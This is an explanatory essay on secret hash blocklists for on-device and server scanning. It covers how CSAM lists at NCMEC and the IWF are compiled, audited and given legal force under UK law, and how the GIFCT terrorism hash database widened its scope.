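# Secret blocklists and who decides what on-device scanners prohibit

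## How a secret blocklist works and which decisions it hides

A blocklist is a list of items that software must block, flag or report. Browsers check web addresses against one to warn people about fraudulent sites, and antivirus programs check files against one to catch known malware. Online services use blocklists to find copies of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among the pictures their customers upload. The entries are usually hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program computes from a file and from which nobody can readily recover the file. Hashes let a company search for illegal pictures without keeping any, but they also mean that hardly anyone can read the list. People whose files the software checks cannot tell what the list forbids, who forbade it or when an entry was added. Because a program can hash any file, the same method could ban a leaked document, a song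 or the weights of an AI model (the numbers that let anyone who has them run the model).

Checks for CSAM have mostly run on companies' servers. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient hold the keys to a message, so the server can't read it. After Meta encrypted Messenger in December 2023, reports of CSAM fell by around 40%, or 6.9 million, in a year, according to *Preventing the upload of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in E2EE environments* (2025) by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that compiles a list of CSAM hashes. On-device scanning, also known as client-side scanning, checks files on the user's own phone or computer before they are encrypted. Apple published the first concrete design in 2021 but never launched it.

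### How an entry reaches a phone

*Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google, distinguishes the curator, the organisation that decides which items go on the list, from the enforcer, the company or authority that puts the list into use. One body can do both jobs, and one enforcer can draw on several curators.

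*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a critique by fourteen security researchers, describes how such a blocklist works. The enforcer chooses a hash function, the procedure that turns a file into a hash, and gives it to the curator. The curator runs it on a collection of forbidden items and sends back the hashes. The enforcer builds them into its software, and the list arrives on people's devices with an ordinary system update. The device then hashes the files it is set to check and looks for each result on the list. If nothing matches, the device handles the file as usual and its owner notices nothing. A match may trigger a warning, block the file, or send a report to the company, the police or a child's parents, sometimes after a second automated scan and human review. The curator keeps revising the list, and later updates carry the changes.

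The list can be stored on a server or split between the server and the device. The IWF describes designs that do this and use private set intersection, a cryptographic procedure that lets two parties find the items they have in common without revealing the rest.

Supporters see little new in this. Sexton (2026), writing as the IWF's chief technology officer in *Separating fact from fiction*, compared it with antivirus software, which also looks for the signatures of known bad files. Abelson and colleagues had already objected that antivirus software works for the device's owner, whereas this kind of scanner works against the owner. Sexton's comparison describes the mechanism fairly, but outsiders can check antivirus software much more freely. Researchers routinely share malware samples and test antivirus products against them, while only a few authorised bodies may do that with CSAM.

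### Two kinds of hash

A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba. "Hello", which differs by exactly one bit, produces a string that begins 185f8db3, and the remaining characters bear no resemblance either. Chen, Gan and Yu (2024), in *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia*, call this the avalanche effect. It makes accidental matches practically impossible, but a forbidden picture re-saved at a slightly different quality no longer matches the list.

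A perceptual hash stays the same or similar when someone resizes, compresses or slightly edits an image. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the British communications regulator, works through a toy version. Shrink the picture, turn it grey and cut it into a grid of five squares by five. Average the brightness within each square. Then label every square 1 or 0 according to which side of the overall average it falls on. Ofcom's sample picture gives

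01000 01010 01010 01111 11011

Brightening the whole picture a little raises the squares and the average together, so the hash doesn't change. Cropping a sliver off one edge may move one square across the average, which changes one of the hash's 25 digits. The software therefore needs a rule for how many digits can differ before two hashes no longer match. If the rule allows two differences, 326 of the roughly 33.5 million possible strings match a given entry. If it allows five, 68,406 do. Real perceptual hashes are longer (64 digits in some common functions), and real pictures are not spread evenly over the possible strings, but a looser rule still catches more altered copies and more innocent pictures.

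An innocent image can match a blocked one even when the scanner requires identical hashes. Ofcom reproduces two unrelated, unmanipulated photographs that have the same hash under Apple's NeuralHash function. Sexton's claim that "If two signatures match, the underlying files match" is therefore true of a sound cryptographic hash but not of a perceptual one. For the related task of telling authentic media from AI-made media, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), a Microsoft team, judged in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that perceptual hashes cannot give high-confidence results, though they can still help a human investigator.

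Suppose a list contains Ofcom's string and, on the next line, 00110 11001 10100 01011 00101. One comes from a photograph of abuse and the other from a cartoon of a president. A reader cannot tell which is which from the digits, because the digits record only where a picture is light or dark, not what it depicts. A reader who suspects that the list bans a particular cartoon can hash the cartoon and look for the result, given a readable list and a copy of the hash function. This check covers only the pictures the reader thinks to try, so it cannot show that the list contains no political cartoons. A match would not prove bad intent either, because some forbidden picture might happen to have the same hash.

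Someone could also create that coincidence deliberately. Abelson and colleagues describe an attacker who alters a real abuse image until its hash matches that of the picture the attacker wants to suppress. The curator's analysts would see abuse in the submitted image and add it in good faith. An inspector who later examined every image in the collection would find nothing wrong with it. Researchers have produced such collisions in experiments, though Ofcom noted in 2022 that there was little evidence on how well the attacks would scale to working systems.

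### Reasons for secrecy, and what it costs

The most obvious reason outsiders cannot check a blocklist is legal. In many countries, possessing CSAM is an offence, and a company that finds it must report and destroy it. Only a few organisations are legally allowed to keep the images, so only they can see which image each hash represents.

Another reason for secrecy is to make evasion harder. An offender who had the list and the hash function could keep editing a picture and testing it until it no longer matched. Thomas and colleagues quote the developers of Signal, an encrypted messenger whose code is otherwise public, on why they keep their spam filter closed: "spammers would just read it and adjust their tactics". According to Ofcom, many of the published attacks on perceptual hashing require a copy of the hash function or knowledge of at least one entry on the list.

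Some hashes also reveal information about the original image. The researcher Neal Krawetz showed that a hash from PhotoDNA, the Microsoft function that many services use for CSAM, can yield a grey thumbnail 26 pixels square, enough in some cases to recognise a face. Publishing such hashes would expose the victims. Abelson and colleagues, who report the finding, thought Apple's shorter hashes were much less vulnerable. Other kinds of blocklist can be sensitive too. A phishing list, for example, may name a respectable company whose website criminals have taken over.

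These are good reasons, and the second and third get stronger when the list moves from a guarded server to millions of phones. Ofcom says that researchers have extracted parts of hash functions or databases from software on people's devices, and that countermeasures are harder there than on a server. If the list on a phone is unencrypted, a skilled offender may therefore be able to read it even though ordinary users can't.

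The main problem with secrecy is that outsiders cannot catch a wrong entry, whether it was added by mistake or on purpose. Ofcom makes this point under the heading "Inscrutability of the hash database" and adds that if nobody has kept the original files, nobody can confirm that a match is correct or move the list to a better hash function. Abelson and colleagues expect pressure to exploit this: governments could order additions, and criminals or foreign intelligence services could bribe a curator's staff or break into its computers. They say it is unclear how anyone would detect the result if the items must stay secret.

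Thomas and colleagues distinguish two kinds of outside auditor who could check the list. A privileged auditor may see the forbidden items and can judge whether they belong there, but needs a relationship with the enforcer and, for CSAM, protection from prosecution. An unprivileged auditor, who could be a judge, a journalist or a member of the public, does not need the enforcer's permission but never sees the list. This auditor works only from public data and whatever a user chooses to hand over, such as a record of the exchange that led to a block.

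### What a root hash can prove

Auditors without privileged access have one solid cryptographic tool, the Merkle tree. In a small example, the list has four entries, A, B, C and D, and H is a cryptographic hash function.

- Hash each entry: a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C), d = H(D).
- Join neighbours and hash again: p = H(a, b) and q = H(c, d).
- Hash those two together: R = H(p, q).

R is the root hash, and publishing it commits the enforcer to the exact contents of the list. If the enforcer replaces D, then d, q and R all change. The tree also lets the enforcer prove that C is on the list without handing over the other entries. The enforcer supplies d and p. The device computes c, combines it with d to get q, combines q with p, and compares the result with the published R. This proof takes two extra hashes for a list of four and twenty for a list of a million, because each level of the tree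 halves the number of entries that remain.

If every phone checks its list against the same published root, the enforcer cannot secretly send one person a special version. But an enforcer could show one root to most people and another to a few. Browsers use certificates to confirm that a website is genuine, and these certificates already have public logs built on Merkle trees. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) finds that proofs of inclusion in these logs do not by themselves guarantee transparency, since a dishonest log operator can present different versions to different people. The usual remedy is for devices or independent witnesses to compare the roots they receive.

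A root hash is also valid whatever the list contains, even if it is full of political cartoons. Every addition changes the root, but legitimate lists are added to all the time, so a new root is not suspicious. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, divide the criticisms of such systems into doubts about the set of hashes and doubts about the implementation, and conclude that technology alone cannot fully settle either. Cryptographic designs that let outsiders check a secret list provide more assurance than a root hash alone, but they are more complex.

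### Six decisions behind one blocked file

The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, divides the policing of online content into definition, detection, evaluation, enforcement, appeal and education. Its report on encrypted services, *Outside Looking In* (Kamara, Knodel and colleagues, 2021), observes that when an automatic filter blocks content at upload, detection, evaluation and enforcement may happen in a single step. The user sees one event, but it depends on six decisions: which category to forbid, which items fall in it, how close a match must be, which devices receive the list, what happens on a match, and who hears a complaint. The same body seldom makes all six, and any of them can change without the others changing.

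Of the decisions behind a blocklist, legislators and the press argue about which category of material to prohibit. The category is easy to widen because a hash doesn't show what kind of material it represents. Abelson and colleagues say that only policy keeps a scanner for abuse images from searching for other material. Thomas and colleagues are less alarmed because each new category needs curators, reliable data and some means of audit, and they think only a handful, such as phishing and CSAM, have these today. Those requirements are a real obstacle for an enforcer that wants a good list, but they would hardly slow a government that wanted to block forty particular photographs.

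The curator routinely decides which items fall in the category, and even for CSAM, laws differ on what it includes. The enforcer can limit the effect of the curator's judgement, for instance by acting only on entries that several curators have signed.

Platforms can set how close a match must be, and Ofcom expects them to adjust this setting to their purposes. Loosening it enlarges the set of blocked pictures without adding an entry to the blocklist, so a published root hash would not change. Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review*, which concerns intimate images on online services, ties the amount of human checking partly to whether a provider has tuned its matching to catch as much as possible and whether anyone has verified the hashes.

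An enforcer can also ship one list worldwide, a different one in each country, or in principle a list for a single phone. Thomas and colleagues want any two devices that check the same file in the same period to get the same answer, so that an addition forced by one government would show up everywhere.

People who otherwise agree about scanning disagree about what should happen when a file matches the blocklist. Blocking the file without telling anyone protects privacy better, but *Enabling Child Sexual Abuse Detection in E2EE Spaces* (2025) concedes that it limits prosecution and help for victims. Reporting the match helps the police more but makes each false match far more serious. Some arrangements fall in between. Under British proposals for search engines from June 2026, the first match to an unverified hash would count as potentially illegal and go to review, according to Digital Watch's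 *UK proposes hash-matching rules to combat intimate image abuse in search results*.

Complaints get the least attention. Stockwell, Wake and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-preserving Moderation of Illegal Online Content*, want users to be able to appeal against a block at any time, and Sexton also calls for robust redress for false positives. Yet the on-device protections that Thomas and colleagues surveyed gave users no way to contest a verdict or to prove to an outsider that it had occurred. Even if there were a way, anyone who disputed an entry would reveal that they had the file. That is harmless for a phishing link, but someone disputing a picture that a secret list classes as child abuse has to admit to a stranger that they possess it and hope that the list is wrong.

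## The child-abuse hash lists of NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation

Two of the main curators of hashes of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) are charities. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is an American non-profit that also handles the reports US companies must file when they find CSAM. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) does similar work in Britain, where it runs a public hotline and asks websites to take images down. Neither publishes its list, so outsiders can judge its accuracy only by looking at how staff choose the entries and who has checked them.

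### How an image gets on the lists

NCMEC gets candidates for its hash list through the CyberTipline, a national reporting system that received 36 million reports in 2023. US law requires companies to report the CSAM they find but not to search for it. NCMEC's software compares the reported files with known ones. A new image goes on the list after three reviews, according to NCMEC's *Helping Child Survivors* (2024). The legal standard is the federal definition of child pornography, which broadly covers photographs, videos and realistic computer-made images of someone under 18 in sexually explicit conduct.

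The IWF's analysts search the web and take reports from the public, the police and internet companies, according to the IWF's *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery* (2019). They also grade images from the Child Abuse Image Database, a secure government collection. Ofcom (2026) reported in January that the IWF is the only body outside law enforcement with access to the database and has graded more than two million of its images. British law bans "indecent" photographs of anyone under 18, which can include pictures that show no sexual activity. It also bans some drawings and cartoons. An image can therefore belong on the IWF's list without meeting NCMEC's criteria.

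Curators remove a wrong entry if their staff notice it, a company's moderators question a match, or the person affected complains. The IWF has an appeals procedure, and in 2008 it removed a Wikipedia page from its separate list of web addresses after a public protest. A wrong hash probably attracts fewer complaints than a blocked web page, because fewer people encounter it and hardly any of them can tell which list it came from.

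### How often trained reviewers agree

Many people in this field treat triple verification, in which three trained reviewers must agree, as the gold standard. For *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026) interviewed 14 people, ten of them hotline staff, from seven organisations in early 2025 about how it works in practice. The IWF took part, but NCMEC did not reply to the invitation. Five of the seven organisations run hash databases, and the researchers concealed which was which.

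| Organisation | Reviews needed before listing | Can reviewers see earlier votes? | Size of database |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three | No | 2–10 million |
| B | No set number; members add hashes directly | Unknown | 2–10 million |
| C | Three | Yes | Under 500,000 |
| D | One, two, three or more, depending on the image | Sometimes | 2–10 million |
| E | Two (formerly three) | Yes | Over 10 million |

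Organisation C has a small list because it accepts only images of severe abuse of real children under 13. Organisation D requires several reviews when an image is ambiguous, especially if the child looks 14 or older. Organisation E, which has the largest list, dropped the third review after finding in an internal evaluation that it added little.

The rule for disputed images matters as much as the number of votes. Organisation A keeps a disputed image in a queue, where more colleagues may review it, and lists it once three of them have identified it as illegal. If 30% of trained reviewers would class a borderline picture as CSAM, the chance that the first three all do so is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If reviewing continues until either answer has three votes, the picture's chance of being listed rises to about 16%.

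Rottier and colleagues then ran an experiment with Dutch National Police staff, not hotline analysts. One officer had already sorted 2,031 images and videos into CSAM, animal pornography and other. In May 2025, two colleagues who do this work every day sorted them again. The two agreed on 89.4% of the first 1,000 files, which they sorted without seeing earlier votes, and on 97.1% of the remaining 1,031, where they could see them. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, rose from 0.670 to 0.893.

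Reviewers agreed more on videos than on still images in the blind round, with a kappa of 0.812 for videos and 0.601 for images. The researchers could compare all three votes only in the second round. In that round, at least one reviewer disagreed on 8.4% of files, even though each could see the others' choices.

This small test compared two people, and they saw different files in each round, so the files may explain some of the gap. It also measured agreement, not accuracy. Three reviewers can share a mistake, and all the interviewees had taken the same Interpol training. Still, the most likely explanation for much of the gap is that reviewers drift towards the votes they can see, as Rottier and colleagues warn. Three such votes are weaker evidence than three independent ones, and at least three of the five databases let reviewers see earlier votes some or all of the time.

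The two reviewers went through 49 disputed items with the researchers. Often only one of them had recognised that a picture belonged to a known series. One said of such a picture, "On its own, this image is not punishable". Dutch case law allows the police to class a whole series as CSAM if at least one item in it shows explicit abuse. A list compiled this way can contain pictures that look harmless to anyone who sees them individually, including an auditor. The reviewers also disagreed about people's ages and whether poses were sexual. Both tended to choose "other" when unsure about age, but they differed in how unsure they had to be before doing so.

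The interviewees split evenly on the remedy, with seven supporting a double check and seven a triple check. All of them mentioned the psychological strain of viewing this material, which each extra review increases. One, whose organisation had moved to two reviews, called the third a "massive waste of time and reviewers". A police reviewer preferred a smaller, more accurate database to a large, unreliable one.

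### The Concentrix audit of NCMEC's list

Only one audit seems to have tested a whole CSAM list file by file. Concentrix, a company that moderates content for large corporations, reviewed NCMEC's list in late 2023 and published its results in April 2024. Nine moderators covered 538,922 unique files (325,885 videos and 213,037 images). Each file had two separate reviews against the federal definition, and Concentrix (2024) concluded that 99.99% of the files met it.

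The remaining 0.01% comes to 59 files, or about one in 9,100. Fifty did not meet the definition, and five more were cartoons that showed sexual exploitation of a child but also fell outside the definition. Two videos were damaged and would not play, and in two other files the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child or an adult. NCMEC told Concentrix that it had removed all 59 in less than five business days.

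That is a low error rate, but it counts entries, not the people affected. If one of the 50 was a widely shared legal picture of an adult, it could have produced more false matches than the correct matches from thousands of rare files combined. Concentrix did not report how long the 59 had been on the list or how many users' files they had matched.

The audit covered every file rather than a sample, so if NCMEC's collection had contained a few hundred political cartoons or leaked documents, the moderators would have come across them. This is good evidence that nobody was using the list for some other purpose on any significant scale in late 2023. Because people looked at the pictures, it is much better evidence than a root hash could supply.

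The audit is weaker evidence about borderline files. The moderators' task under the contract was to agree or disagree with NCMEC's assessment, so they knew that NCMEC had already classed every file as illegal. The Dutch experiment suggests that such knowledge increases agreement. The moderators also worked fast. NCMEC describes a three-month audit, but Concentrix dates it from 16 October to 8 December 2023, just under eight weeks. Each file received two reviews, for a total of 1,077,844, and the moderators spent between 40% and 65% of their working week on them. If they worked eight-hour days, they had roughly four to six seconds for each review, even though most of the files were videos. That may be long enough to recognise the abuse of a small child, but it is very little time to judge whether someone is 17 or 19.

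The auditor, Concentrix, was not fully independent of NCMEC. NCMEC chose it through a competitive tender, trained its moderators on the review tools and housed them at NCMEC's office in Rochester, New York. The moderators used NCMEC's review system, technology and protocols. Concentrix donated the work, which was worth $300,000. Its site director stated that NCMEC did not intervene after the audit began, and there is no sign that it did. But the moderators saw the files that NCMEC's system showed them, and Concentrix did not report recomputing the hashes from those files or comparing those hashes with the list that companies download. The audit could have missed an extra hash with no file behind it, or an abuse image that an attacker had altered so that its hash matched an innocent picture.

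The result also applies to only one date, and NCMEC keeps adding entries. It does not seem to have published a second audit. Ken Macdonald, a former Director of Public Prosecutions, reviewed the IWF's work against human rights law in 2013, and Mark Hedley, a retired High Court judge, later led inspections of its hotline. Outside inspections like these can test whether analysts apply the law properly, but they do not measure errors across a whole list.

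### One platform for several curators' hashes

Concentrix checked the hashes that NCMEC itself had created, but companies can also download hashes from NCMEC that it did not create. On 12 December 2019 the IWF began distributing its PhotoDNA hashes through a platform that NCMEC hosts for companies in the United States and elsewhere. The IWF's list had more than 420,000 unique hashes at the time, and adding them brought the platform's total to more than 3.5 million. IWF members could still get these hashes, and hashes in other formats, directly from the charity.

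This arrangement is convenient for companies, and it helps victims because an image the IWF finds can soon be on the lists of services that have never dealt with the IWF. The IWF assured companies that it had verified every hash it contributed, but it did not describe any second check by NCMEC. An American company that uses these hashes therefore relies on a British analyst's judgment of an image, possibly under a broader legal standard than American law sets.

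Sharing hash lists also spreads their errors. Rottier and colleagues point out that one false positive can contaminate detection systems worldwide, because providers act on the hashes without verifying them again. If one curator's mistake reaches a company by two routes, the company might mistake the duplicate for independent confirmation. A correction at the source fully fixes the mistake only if every company that copied the hash applies the update.

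### Charities with public functions

NCMEC and the IWF are private in form, which affects who can hold them to account. They are somewhere between a government department and a private club. A department that kept a secret list of banned pictures would have to answer to courts and legislators for it, while a club that kept one for its members would have more freedom, and its members could leave.

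NCMEC gets most of its money from the federal government, and federal law gives it duties, including running the CyberTipline and passing its reports to law enforcement. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court had to decide whether this made NCMEC a government entity or agent. AOL's scanner had matched one of four images attached to a customer's email, and AOL sent the email to NCMEC. An analyst there opened it and looked at all four attachments without a warrant. The customer, Walter Ackerman, argued that this was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment, which restrains the government but not private parties.

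Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on that court, wrote in the opinion that NCMEC was a governmental entity and that, even if it were not, it had acted as the government's agent. Companies had to send their reports to NCMEC, and the law let it receive and keep images that other private bodies could not lawfully possess. Ackerman gained little from the ruling, because the courts later allowed the evidence after finding that the searchers had acted in good faith. The 2016 ruling binds federal courts in only six states.

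*Ackerman* concerned the opening of an email, not the making of a list, but it helps explain why scanning in the United States has stayed voluntary. When a company chooses to scan its customers' files, courts generally treat the scan as a private search. If Congress ordered companies to scan with NCMEC's list, defendants could argue that the companies had become agents of the state and that every match was a warrantless search. Courts might then throw out evidence against some of the offenders the order was meant to catch. Because scanning is voluntary, companies can also choose which list to use, and NCMEC hoped that the Concentrix audit would persuade more of them to use its own.

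The IWF said in its response to an Ofcom consultation that the internet industry provides almost all of its funding, with 60% coming from its 200 members. These include social media platforms, internet providers and mobile networks, so many of the companies that use the list also pay for it. They have good reason to want an accurate list, since false matches waste their time and drive away customers, but less reason to want outsiders to examine it.

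In 2019 the IWF described itself as "independent of government and police". It does not answer to ministers, but it has close ties to the state. It grades images from the government's database, and The Independent reported that the Home Office helped to fund Image Intercept, the IWF's tool for platforms that lack the resources to protect their sites. In November 2025 the IWF signed a memorandum of understanding with Ofcom, which will use IWF data to inform its policy. In an audit, Macdonald treated the IWF's decisions as public acts that a court could review, despite its private funding. But people could bring such a case only if they learned that the IWF had made a decision about their picture.

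### How British rules give the lists legal force

Britain has gone further than the United States by making hash matching part of its legal standards for platforms. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to protect users from illegal content, and Ofcom writes codes of practice that describe how. Companies may meet their duties in other ways, but following the codes counts as compliance, so ignoring them is risky. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of global turnover, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Tech firms must start protecting UK users from illegal content* (2025).

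The hash-matching measure in Ofcom's *Draft Illegal Content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services*, which date from December 2024, covers three groups of services:

- services at high risk of CSAM images that have more than 700,000 monthly users in the UK
- file-storage and file-sharing services at high risk, whatever their size
- large services at medium or high risk

Where technically feasible, these services should use perceptual hashes to check images and videos that users share publicly. They should check existing content as well as new uploads.

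Ofcom's measure asks for hashes from at least one supplier with expertise in identifying CSAM, and the set as a whole must reflect the full range of CSAM that is illegal in the UK, including indecent images that may not show sexual activity. The measure does not name the IWF, but the IWF's list fits this description very well. NCMEC's own list might not be enough by itself because it follows the narrower American definition.

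The supplier must have arrangements to identify CSAM correctly before adding a hash, to avoid plainly discriminating, to keep its database up to date and to protect it from interference, including by its own staff. It must also review entries that someone suspects are wrong and remove them where appropriate. Ofcom sets no minimum number of reviewers and requires no outside audit. A service may also add hashes from its own moderators, under somewhat lighter conditions.

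Under the measure, services should also regularly obtain and use the latest version of the supplier's database. When an IWF analyst adds an image, companies across the country should start looking for it, and neither Ofcom nor Parliament has to approve the entry. The list could hardly keep up with new abuse otherwise. But this means that Ofcom's fines back the daily decisions of a charity that is largely responsible for checking those decisions itself.

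Users can appeal to a service that removes their picture. If the appeal succeeds, Ofcom expects the service to restore the picture and, where possible, to stop its software from removing it again. Ofcom's code does not spell out how the hash list's curator should learn of the mistake, so other platforms may go on blocking the same picture.

Ofcom began enforcement with file-sharing services soon after the duties took effect in March 2025. Some installed perceptual hash matching, while others blocked visitors from the UK. Two providers that adopted the technology faced no further action, according to SCL's *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations*. So a small service can have to choose between using a list and blocking UK users, even though the measure is formally a recommendation.

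The codes' hash-matching measure does not apply to private messages. The Act separately lets Ofcom issue a Technology Notice, which can require a provider to use accredited technology to find CSAM in private as well as public communications. On an end-to-end encrypted service, such a notice could in practice mean on-device scanning.

On 16 November 2026 the online safety minister laid amendments to four codes, and one new code, before Parliament. Murray (2026) explained in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* that hash matching for CSAM would extend to pornography services that host users' uploads, and that services should also use it against terrorist material. Ofcom further recommends technology to detect abuse images that nobody has identified before, which a list of known hashes cannot do. These measures are not yet in force. Either House can object during a 40-day scrutiny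 period, and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues the amended codes.

Hannah Swirsky, the IWF's head of policy, said in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026) that the charity was proud its evidence had helped to shape the codes. Ofcom had good reason to consult the IWF, since few organisations know the subject better. Wider duties also increase demand for the IWF's list, and the companies that need the list pay the IWF membership fees.

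Ofcom had already added another category in May 2026, when it recommended hash matching for intimate images shared without consent, including explicit deepfakes (*Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images*, 2026). If Parliament accepts the November measures, the codes will cover three categories of hash matching, up from one in March 2025. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on using proactive technology against a wider range of harms.

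## The shared terrorism hash database and how its scope grew

Ofcom wants to add terrorist material to its hash-matching codes, and technology companies already curate a large shared blocklist of it. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017, and it became an independent non-profit in 2020. Its hash-sharing database lets one company alert the others to a video or picture it has found. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) lists 39 members at the end of 2025, including TikTok, GitHub and the AI company Anthropic. X, formerly Twitter, left in 2025 to concentrate on its own safety work.

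### How members add and use an entry

When a member company finds a video it regards as terrorist, it hashes the video and labels the hash. If the video fits GIFCT's taxonomy, a published set of rules on what members may add, the hash goes into the database. If someone uploads the same video to another member's platform, that platform flags the match for a human reviewer and decides what to do under its own policies. An entry therefore doesn't remove anything by itself. Members can also choose to use only hashes with certain labels.

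Only GIFCT and members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use the database. Meta managed it until 2022, and five of the 14 companies with access in 2021 were not members. Those five lost access when GIFCT took over, as GIFCT (2022) reported. Governments have no access, though they may suggest content to GIFCT or to a member.

NCMEC and the IWF look at the images they list, but GIFCT cannot see the content behind its members' hashes. The company that added a hash keeps the original content and eventually deletes it under its own retention policy. After that, the hash may be impossible to check.

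### One video, several meanings

An abuse image is illegal in many countries no matter who posts it or why, but with terrorist content the reason matters. An armed group may post a film of an execution as propaganda, a broadcaster may show part of it on the news, and an investigator may keep a copy as evidence of a war crime, yet all three copies can have the same hash.

Governments do not agree on what terrorism is. Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan (2021) warned in *Human Rights Assessment* that some official definitions may cover speech that international human-rights law protects. GIFCT commissioned the study from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR). Tech Against Terrorism, which compiles a separate list, adds in *Understanding Hash List Sizes* that work on other online harms has had decades of legal frameworks and investment behind it.

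GIFCT's 2022 rules reduce the problem by restricting hashing based on who made the content. Members can hash an attacker's own film but not a bystander's footage of the same attack. This protects witnesses, but when a journalist reuses the attacker's film, a human reviewer still has to notice the context.

### From a sanctions list to a theory of behaviour

At first, members could add only images and videos from groups under United Nations sanctions. GIFCT has described this rule in two ways. In 2022 it cited the Security Council's Consolidated Sanctions List, which covers every UN sanctions regime, but in later reports it cited the list under Resolution 1267, which covers only Al-Qaida and ISIL. Under either description, the companies relied on a public list that they did not write.

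The database's tie to listed groups loosened on 15 March 2019, when a gunman live-streamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. He belonged to no listed group, so the companies created a new label for his video. GIFCT was still a consortium of companies at the time, and its reports do not say who made the decision, only that "the need for a separate hash label was declared".

GIFCT soon turned the exception into a procedure, the Content Incident Protocol, which it activated that October when an attacker live-streamed an assault on a synagogue in Halle, Germany. By 2022 the protocol applied to video by an attacker or accomplice that showed murder or attempted murder and was on a member's platform or bound to reach one. The event could be terrorism, violent extremism or "mass violence", so the attacker did not need a political motive. GIFCT has since opened the database to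 video of attacks on a bank in Louisville and a high school in Perry, Iowa.

Today GIFCT's Operating Board must approve hash sharing for each new attack. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube sit on the board as founders, and the other members elect up to two more companies. After the board approves hash sharing, GIFCT informs its members and the relevant governments and lists the attack publicly. GIFCT and its members shared information about 113 violent incidents in 2025, but only two of them, stabbings in Finland and Russia, led to hash sharing. Thirteen incidents have led to hash sharing since 2019.

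The next enlargement was slower and involved more people. In February 2021 GIFCT began a consultation on the taxonomy and paid for five proposals from outside experts. On 20 July, GIFCT's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Preventing Terrorist and Violent Extremist Exploitation* (2021) gave notice that details of the expansion would follow at a summit the next week. GIFCT (2021) also published a report on the taxonomy, which led to three additions:

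- manifestos by attackers
- branded publications by terrorist and violent extremist groups, usually PDFs
- web addresses that lead to material the taxonomy already covered, supplied by Tech Against Terrorism

By December 2022 GIFCT had added some manifestos and finished the technical work for web addresses, and it planned to start on publications in 2023. Outsiders had advised on the change but had no vote. Allison-Hope and colleagues observed that decision-making power in GIFCT rested solely with companies.

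Human-rights advisers were among those who wanted the taxonomy to grow. Counter-terrorism has concentrated on Islamist groups, and a database tied to the UN list repeated that bias and missed most white-supremacist violence. Allison-Hope and colleagues therefore recommended that GIFCT define terrorist content by behaviour instead of by group. They also saw a danger in this, because violent extremism is harder to define than terrorism and has no clear boundary with hate speech or non-violent extremism. A rule about behaviour is fairer than a list of named groups, but it is harder to check because it leaves more to the judgement of whoever applies it.

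GIFCT has moved towards including content based on behaviour, perhaps further than the three additions suggest. In 2022 it described behavioural labels, such as "glorification of terrorist acts", mainly as a way to help members sort entries. In its report for 2024, GIFCT (2025) called these labels one of the "pathways for adding hashes", alongside the UN list and the attack labels. The wording may be loose, but if GIFCT means it literally, a company can add a video because it glorifies an attack, even if neither a listed group nor an attacker made it. That would be a bigger change than the addition of manifestos, and GIFCT has not said exactly when it happened.

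### What the database contains

GIFCT publishes approximate totals of both individual hashes and "distinct items". A distinct item is a cluster of files that look the same, or nearly the same, to the human eye.

| | Late 2022 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes | 2.1 million | 2.3 million | 2.4 million |
| Distinct items | 370,000 | 408,000 | 408,000 |
| Images | 280,000 | 330,000 | 329,000 |
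| Videos | 90,000 | 78,000 | 79,000 |
| Texts | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The database has about six hashes for each distinct item, largely because people keep posting altered copies. Material from the killing of one person in Udaipur, India, in 2022 accounts for 119,764 hashes, or 5% of the database. Material from the Christchurch attack accounts for another 90,772. The database grew by about 123,500 hashes in 2025, but the number of distinct items hardly changed, so most of the new hashes were probably versions of known items, unless members removed about as many items as they added.

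The number of texts has stayed at about 200 since 2022, so the extension to manifestos and publications has had little effect on the database. The published totals don't include web addresses, so they don't show whether the plan to add them ever took effect. GIFCT lists "URL-sharing protocols" as a subject for a members' group to explore in 2026.

About 92% of hashes have a behavioural label. Of these, 76% are labelled as glorification, 16% as graphic violence, 6% as recruitment or instruction, and 2% as imminent threats. Glorification, the largest category, is also the vaguest. GIFCT defined it as content that "glorifies, praises, condones, or celebrates attacks after the fact". There is much more room for good-faith disagreement about whether a speech or a song condones an attack than about whether a video shows a murder.

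### The critics and GIFCT's replies

BSR's researchers consulted about 40 people and organisations outside GIFCT's membership. Many feared that the database would lead platforms to remove journalism, legitimate political speech and records of human-rights abuses, and that Muslims would suffer most from the mistakes. They also worried that a few large companies, which contributed most of the hashes, would spread their own rules to the rest of the internet. Another concern was that small platforms might lack the staff to check each match, but people who knew these platforms told BSR that they often had the staff, because companies without automated moderation have to review content by hand.

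The objection that removing content can destroy evidence is harder to answer. Allison-Hope and colleagues reported that US law lets companies keep most removed content for only 90 days unless the authorities ask them to preserve it. The faster platforms find and delete a video, the more likely it is to be gone before war-crimes investigators learn it existed. BSR advised GIFCT to press for a legal exemption, and GIFCT was still discussing this with governments and others in late 2022.

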